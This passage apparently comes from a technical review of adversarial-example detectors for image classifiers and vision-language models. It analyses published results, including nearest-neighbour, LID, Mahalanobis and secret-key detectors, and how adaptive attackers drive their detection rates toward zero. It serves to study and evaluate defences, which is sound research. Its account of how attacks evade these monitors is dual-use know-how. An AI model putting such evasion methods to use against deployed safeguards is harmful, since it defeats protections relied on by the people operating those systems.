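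The last column gives the best classifiers that Tramèr used for comparison, which later work may have overtaken. Of the 14 detectors in the full survey, 12 implied a classifier far better than those, though their developers had not claimed such a breakthrough. Most had tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector, so stronger attacks would probably have succeeded, and later attacks did break many of the detectors. One claim for MNIST allowed perturbations of length 8.9, more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed that much change can often replace a digit with a real one of another class, which no detector can be expected to flag.

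The converse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can reject any input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2 of it. Suppose it accepts an image that was attacked within a budget of ε and has the wrong label. Then everything within ε/2 of that image has the wrong label too, including the point halfway back to the original. That point is within ε/2 of the original, which contradicts the classifier's robustness. Detection is thus easier than classification, but only by a factor of two in the budget, and the construction requires a slow search.

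Systems with certified robustness, whose accuracy is mathematically proven, closely match this factor of two. Tramèr cites a classifier with 39% certified accuracy at 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and a separate detector with 37% at 8/255. When those distances are doubled to 8/255 and 16/255, the figures are 33% and 32%. A theorem showing that neighbourhood distances expose nearly every attack within 8/255 would go far beyond these results, because it would also prove that a classifier exists with nearly 100% certified accuracy at 4/255.

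The reduction applies only to detectors that are right about every input in the ball, including inputs an attacker could not find. A detector with a secret, such as the rounding bits of Kaul and colleagues, might miss adversarial examples that are hard to find. The slow search could still reach those examples and return their wrong labels, so such a detector would not imply a robust classifier. Its security would depend on how well the secret hides those examples, rather than on a geometric separation between clean and adversarial neighbourhoods.

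## How well do distance scores detect attacks in experiments?

Distance scores measured inside a neural network detect many attacks almost perfectly when the attacker doesn't try to evade the detector. Against attackers who do, three studies from 2026 report results ranging from a moderate loss of accuracy to no detection. Where attacks are rare, even a detector that rejects fewer than 2% of clean images would raise more than a hundred false alarms for each attack it catches.

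### Two detectors from 2018

Most current detectors build on two methods from 2018. Ma and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of an input's embedding at several layers. Kimin Lee and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the clean embeddings of each class, with one covariance matrix for all classes, and scored an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. Carlini and Wagner had already shown in 2017 that ten earlier detectors failed against attackers who took them into account.

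Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, compared the two methods with their own newer Mahalanobis detector. This detector estimates a separate covariance matrix for each class after removing atypical clean embeddings or atypical individual coordinates. They tested four oblivious attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet. The new version matched or beat the older detectors on CIFAR-10 when the attack took one large step or several small ones. It did worse than the 2018 Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-100 against attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation.

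Zhang and colleagues blame unstable covariance estimates. This is plausible because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, too few to determine a full covariance matrix for a common ResNet embedding with 512 coordinates. They therefore project the embeddings onto fewer dimensions first, which may discard some of the directions that reveal an attack.

Kaul and colleagues reran the 2018 Mahalanobis detector as a baseline and found it much less reliable. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it correctly classified 91% of inputs for a standard iterative attack but only 74% for one that seeks the shortest perturbation. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 50% for all six attacks, no better than guessing, and its AUC was between 49% and 55%. The lower accuracy on the shortest-perturbation attack fits the earlier finding that attacks are harder to detect when they stop as soon as the label changes.

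However, some of these baseline figures contradict one another. The Mahalanobis detector caught 89% of attacks that change random squares of an image, with a precision of 88%. If half the inputs were clean, it wrongly flagged about 12% of the clean ones. Any score with these detection and false alarm rates has an AUC of at least 78%, but the published AUC is 55%.

### Nearest neighbours in vision-language models

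Hasanebrahimi and colleagues built the four scores described earlier into a detector, GeoDetect. They tested it on two versions of CLIP, one with a ResNet-50 image encoder and one with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They also tested it on ALBEF and TCL, which combine image and text into a fused embedding. The attacks could change each pixel channel by up to 8/255, and some also changed one word of the text.

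In the classification tests, the model labels an image with the class name whose text embedding is closest to the image's. On CLIP with a ResNet, the mean distance to the ten nearest clean embeddings had an AUC of 100% on four datasets and 99.65% on ImageNet. At the threshold that caught 95% of the ImageNet attacks, it flagged 1.62% of clean images. LID did almost as well on ImageNet, with an AUC of 99.3%, and the Mahalanobis distance reached 96.6%. A baseline that uses only the model's confidence in matching an image to a class name had AUCs from 41% to 96% across the five datasets.

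Attacks on the fused embedding were much harder to detect. These are the AUCs on ALBEF with ImageNet, still with an oblivious attacker:

| Score | Attack on the image embedding | Attack on the fused embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Mean nearest-neighbour distance | 98.6% | 51.9% |
| Kernel density | 96.8% | 66.8% |
| LID | 91.9% | 78.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.9% | 81.4% |

The nearest-neighbour detector uses the output of the image encoder, but this attack targets a later stage. The attack can apparently change the fused embedding while leaving the image embedding about as far from its neighbours as before. LID also uses the fused layers, which may be why its performance drops less. The Mahalanobis detector uses only the image encoder and still performed best, so the attack probably shifts the encoder's features in directions where clean images vary little. Even this detector had to flag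 65% of clean images to catch 95% of these attacks.

On TCL with Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, the nearest-neighbour distance had an AUC of 32.9%. The detector flags large distances, but about two times in three, an attacked image was closer to its neighbours than a clean image was to its own. Flagging small distances instead would raise the AUC to 67.1%, but for attacks on the same model's image embedding it would lower the AUC from 96.1% to 3.9%.

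Detection also depends on the dataset. The nearest-neighbour distance detected attacks on ALBEF's fused embedding with an AUC of 99% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 86% on Food-101, 76% on STL-10 and 52% on ImageNet. CIFAR images have to be enlarged several-fold to fit these models, so the clean ones lack the fine detail that an attack adds. This may make the CIFAR tests unusually easy.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues then ran the adaptive attack described earlier, in which the attacker knows the score but not the detector's reference images. The table gives the AUCs for attacks on the image embedding in a task that matches pictures with captions. The adaptive attack in each column targets that column's score.

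| Model and dataset | Nearest neighbours, oblivious | Nearest neighbours, adaptive | LID, oblivious | LID, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with ResNet, Flickr30k | 99.99% | 67.8% | 98.5% | 83.8% |
| CLIP with ResNet, COCO | 99.97% | 74.5% | 99.5% | 93.1% |
| CLIP with transformer, Flickr30k | 100% | 61.2% | 99.4% | 31.6% |
| CLIP with transformer, COCO | 100% | 68.4% | 99.98% | 83.8% |
| ALBEF, Flickr30k | 99.75% | 51.4% | 95.0% | 71.8% |
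| ALBEF, COCO | 98.5% | 71.5% | 91.8% | 89.9% |
| TCL, Flickr30k | 96.1% | 51.3% | 90.9% | 77.2% |
| TCL, COCO | 98.0% | 74.2% | 89.3% | 88.7% |

On ALBEF and TCL with Flickr30k, the nearest-neighbour distance was barely better than guessing. Its AUC of 67.8% on CLIP is not much more useful. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, catching 95% of attacks would require rejecting about 84% of clean images. LID did better in seven of the eight rows, but even its best adaptive result, 93.1%, would require rejecting about a third of clean images. In the remaining row, its AUC was 31.6%, which means that attacked images usually had more normal scores than clean ones.

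Hasanebrahimi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that GeoDetect "continues to reliably distinguish adversarial from clean samples across all models". This is a fair description of LID on COCO, where the AUC stays above 83%, but not of the nearest-neighbour distance on any model, or of LID on Flickr30k for CLIP with a transformer.

LID's better results may also overstate its strength. When the attack targeted the fused embedding on Flickr30k, the adaptive version was easier to detect than the oblivious one, with LID's AUC rising from 74.3% to 89.8% on ALBEF and from 84.7% to 91.8% on TCL. An attacker could use the oblivious attack instead, so the higher AUCs show that the adaptive attack worked badly and are not evidence of a strong detector. Part of the rise could also come from the reference set, which had 32 images instead of 64 in the adaptive tests on these two models. Hasanebrahimi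 and colleagues note that unstable neighbour estimates can mislead an attack. A detector that withstands an attack for this reason may fail against a more careful attacker.

### What does a secret key add?

Kaul and colleagues try to keep the attacker from knowing exactly what the detector measures by using a secret key, whose bits control how pixels are rounded to primes. The detector computes six numbers that compare an image's neighbours in the embedding with its neighbours in the prime-rounded space. Two describe only distances, and the other four also involve the neighbours' class labels. A classifier trained on clean and attacked examples uses these numbers to decide whether the image has been attacked.

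The main tests measured accuracy using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 13 kinds of attack. The false alarm rates in the table follow from the published figures if each test had equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

| Test | Accuracy | Implied false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 12 of the 13 attacks | 95–98% | 1–4% |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian blur | 85.7% | 2% |
| ImageNet, six attacks | 96–98% | 0–6% |
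| Attacks absent from the detector's training | 94–98% | 5–12% |
| Attacks made on another type of network | 87–98% | 1–19% |

Blurred images were the hardest to detect, as Kaul and colleagues expected, and the detector caught 73% of them. It still caught 98% to 100% of new kinds of attack, but false alarms became several times as common. On one of these attacks, an older method that compares the classifier's predictions before and after smoothing the image was slightly more accurate, at 94.5% against 93.5%.

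Several of the distortions counted as attacks could arise by accident. The detector flagged 95% of images rotated by 8 degrees and 96% of images with random changes to five pixels. In ordinary use, a photograph from a tilted camera is harmless, so flagging it would be a false alarm. Kaul and colleagues also report 96.4% accuracy on images with Gaussian noise as evidence that the detector does not confuse harmless noise with an attack, but they do not make clear whether flagging a noisy image counted as correct.

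The high accuracy depends on combining two kinds of comparison. Against the standard iterative attack, comparison with the nearest neighbours alone gave 62.5% accuracy, and comparison with a few fixed cluster centres gave 65.0%. Combining them gave 97.8%, so the detector depends heavily on the cluster centres, which its theorems do not cover.

Kaul and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers who knew the detector's design but not its key. The detector's accuracy fell to between 84% and 90% on CIFAR-10 and two collections of small greyscale images, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST. If false alarms stayed near 2%, the detector caught 70% to 82% of these attacks.

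Cryptographers usually assume that the attacker knows everything except the key. With one bit per channel, a CIFAR-10 image has 2^3,072 possible keys, far too many to try. Having many keys protects the detector only if a wrong key is of little use to the attacker, and here a wrong key is nearly as good as the right one. At the four-digit precision described earlier, changing the key alters the distance between two CIFAR-10 images by at most 0.2, about 2% of the average distance from an image to its nearest neighbour.

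Kaul and colleagues' sensitivity test shows that the key is not what makes attacks detectable. They varied the precision from three digits to eight, and average accuracy stayed between 95.4% and 95.7%. At eight digits, the primes are so close together that changing the key alters a distance by at most about 0.0001, yet the detector works equally well.

In another of their experiments, accuracy was 94% with prime rounding but only 61% to 62% with rounding to Fibonacci numbers, a logarithmic scale or evenly spaced values, which seems to suggest that the primes are essential. But evenly spaced values as close together as the eight-digit primes would leave the image just as intact and should work just as well. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the alternatives used much coarser steps.

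The adaptive tests do not show how much of the remaining accuracy depends on secrecy, because Kaul and colleagues did not test an attacker who has the key. Their adaptive attacks also targeted a rough stand-in for the detector rather than its actual decision, so a better-aimed attack might succeed more often. In GeoDetect's tests, the reference images were also hidden from the attacker, but the nearest-neighbour score still failed.

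### Large changes that keep the label

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) tested a Mahalanobis detector with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. At a threshold that flags 5% of clean images, the detector caught 98% of standard adversarial examples. A detector that flags low confidence caught none of them, because the classifier assigned high confidence to its wrong answers.

The other threat reverses the usual attack, in that the attacker makes a large, visible change to an image but keeps the classifier's original, correct answer. With the largest changes, five people in a pilot study recognised only 8% of the images, while the classifier still labelled all of them correctly. Such images may not cause an immediate error, but they show that a classifier can give confident answers about pictures people can no longer recognise.

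The Mahalanobis detector flagged all of these images on the ResNet-18, whatever the size of the change, and nearly all of them on a larger ResNet with ImageNet photographs. A nearest-neighbour detector that compares only the angles between embeddings flagged none, possibly because these changes mostly alter an embedding's length, which does not affect the angles. That would resemble the earlier finding that attacked embeddings can point in the same direction as clean ones but have a very different length.

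On a vision transformer, the Mahalanobis detector was much weaker. It flagged 1% of images with the smallest changes, 33% with medium changes and 50% with the largest. Borji concludes that the detector's advantage depends on the architecture. But Borji trained this small transformer from scratch, and its accuracy on clean images was 83%. GeoDetect's near-perfect results against oblivious attacks on CLIP with a transformer suggest that not all transformers share this weakness, although the attacks and scores were different.

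When the attacker took the detector into account, detection on the ResNet-18 fell from 100% to zero. At least 99% of the images kept their label, and the changes were as large as before. A second detector, fitted to separate data, also flagged none, so the attacker did not need to know the detector's exact parameters. Measuring distances at an earlier layer caught 22% of the images at first, but none once the attacker accounted for both layers. The attack also worked against an adversarially trained network.

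Borji ran this adaptive test only on the large changes that keep the label, not on standard attacks. A standard attack could be harder to carry out, because it has to move the image's embedding out of its class and also make that embedding look ordinary. The feature attacks described earlier suggest that this is often possible, since they gave an image nearly the same embedding as an unrelated photograph.

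### Thresholds, reference images and unfamiliar data

Borji also found that a badly chosen threshold can make a detector look robust. One version of the Mahalanobis detector, with a separate covariance matrix for each class, seemed to catch every adaptive attack. However, Borji had set its threshold on the same clean images used to fit the detector, and it flagged 77% of new clean images as attacks. With the threshold set on separate images, it caught none of the adaptive attacks.

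This error is easy to make in high dimension because a covariance matrix fits the images used to estimate it better than it fits new ones. Suppose a class has Gaussian embeddings with 512 coordinates, and the defender fits the matrix to 5,000 of them. The squared Mahalanobis distance averages 512 on those images but about 571 on new ones. A threshold that flags 5% of the fitting images would then flag nearly 60% of new ones. With a single matrix fitted to 50,000 images, the rate would be only about 7%. Real networks worsen the problem because they group their training images more tightly than new ones.

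The same error may have made the Mahalanobis baseline of Kaul and colleagues look worse than it is. They set its threshold to give 15% false alarms on the training data. On a vision transformer with CIFAR-10, it flagged at least 95% of attacked images for all six attacks, but its precision was about 50%, so it also flagged nearly all clean images. For one attack, its AUC was 88%. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, its accuracy on that attack could reach about 80% with a well-chosen threshold, but it was actually 53%.

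Their own detector also loses accuracy when they apply its threshold to unfamiliar models. They tested it on attacks against LLaVA and Qwen, two models that answer questions about images. In 14 of 18 tests the AUC was 99%, which would allow an accuracy of about 95% under the same assumption, but the actual accuracy was between 87% and 91%. The threshold was in the wrong place, although the score still ranked the inputs well.

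GeoDetect avoids this difficulty in its tests because its calibration data include examples of the attack being tested. The AUC of a single score does not depend on the threshold, but the LID detector also learns how to weight the network's layers. In practice, the defender would have to learn these weights without examples of the next attack. A threshold set on clean images alone, as in Borji's tests, fixes the false alarm rate in advance but leaves the detection rate unknown.

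Tuning the number of neighbours can also fit a detector too closely to its test. Kaul and colleagues chose eight after trying several values. Accuracy was 97.9% with eight neighbours, 86.2% with ten, 92.6% with twelve and 93.2% with fifteen. They describe the detector as broadly robust to this choice, but a real geometric signal should change gradually with the number of neighbours. The drop of nearly 12 points between eight and ten neighbours suggests that part of the best result is due to luck or tuning.

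The reference set determines what a nearest-neighbour distance measures. GeoDetect draws 128 random clean images for CLIP. On CIFAR-10, about 13 of them belong to each class, so a clean image's ten nearest neighbours can all come from its own class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and the set has only about a 12% chance of containing any image of a given class, so the detector mostly measures distance to unrelated photographs. Its AUC of 99.65% therefore means the attack pushed embeddings away from photographs in general, not only from those of the same class. An attack that moved the embedding close to a real photograph of another class would be a harder test.

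Clean images of an unfamiliar kind can also be far from the reference set. Borji's detector, fitted to CIFAR-10, flagged 70% of unaltered photographs of house numbers. If one input in 100 were a harmless picture of an unfamiliar kind and one in 10,000 were an attack, a million inputs would produce about 7,000 false alarms from the unfamiliar pictures alone, and 98 correct detections.

### How many alarms would be correct?

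When attacks are rare, most flags can be false even if all clean images are familiar. In the oblivious setting on ImageNet, GeoDetect detected 95% of attacks and falsely flagged 1.62% of clean images. If one input in 10,000 is again an attack, a million inputs contain 100 attacks, of which the detector flags 95. It also flags about 16,200 of the 999,900 clean images, so only about one flag in 170 is correct.

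If one input in 100 were an attack, about 37% of flagged inputs would be attacks. If one in 10,000 were an attack, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean image in 10,500 for half of the flagged inputs to be attacks.

The usual test sets are too small to confirm such a low false alarm rate. GeoDetect had no false alarms on CIFAR-10 while detecting 95% of attacks, but it was tested on only about 2,000 clean images. At 95% confidence, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, and at that rate only one flag in 17 would be correct.

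An adaptive attacker would make false alarms far more common. The nearest-neighbour distance reached an AUC of 67.8% on CLIP with Flickr30k, and at that level an operator would have to flag about 840,000 of the million inputs to catch 95% of attacks. About one flag in 8,800 would be correct, compared with one in 10,000 if the operator picked inputs at random.
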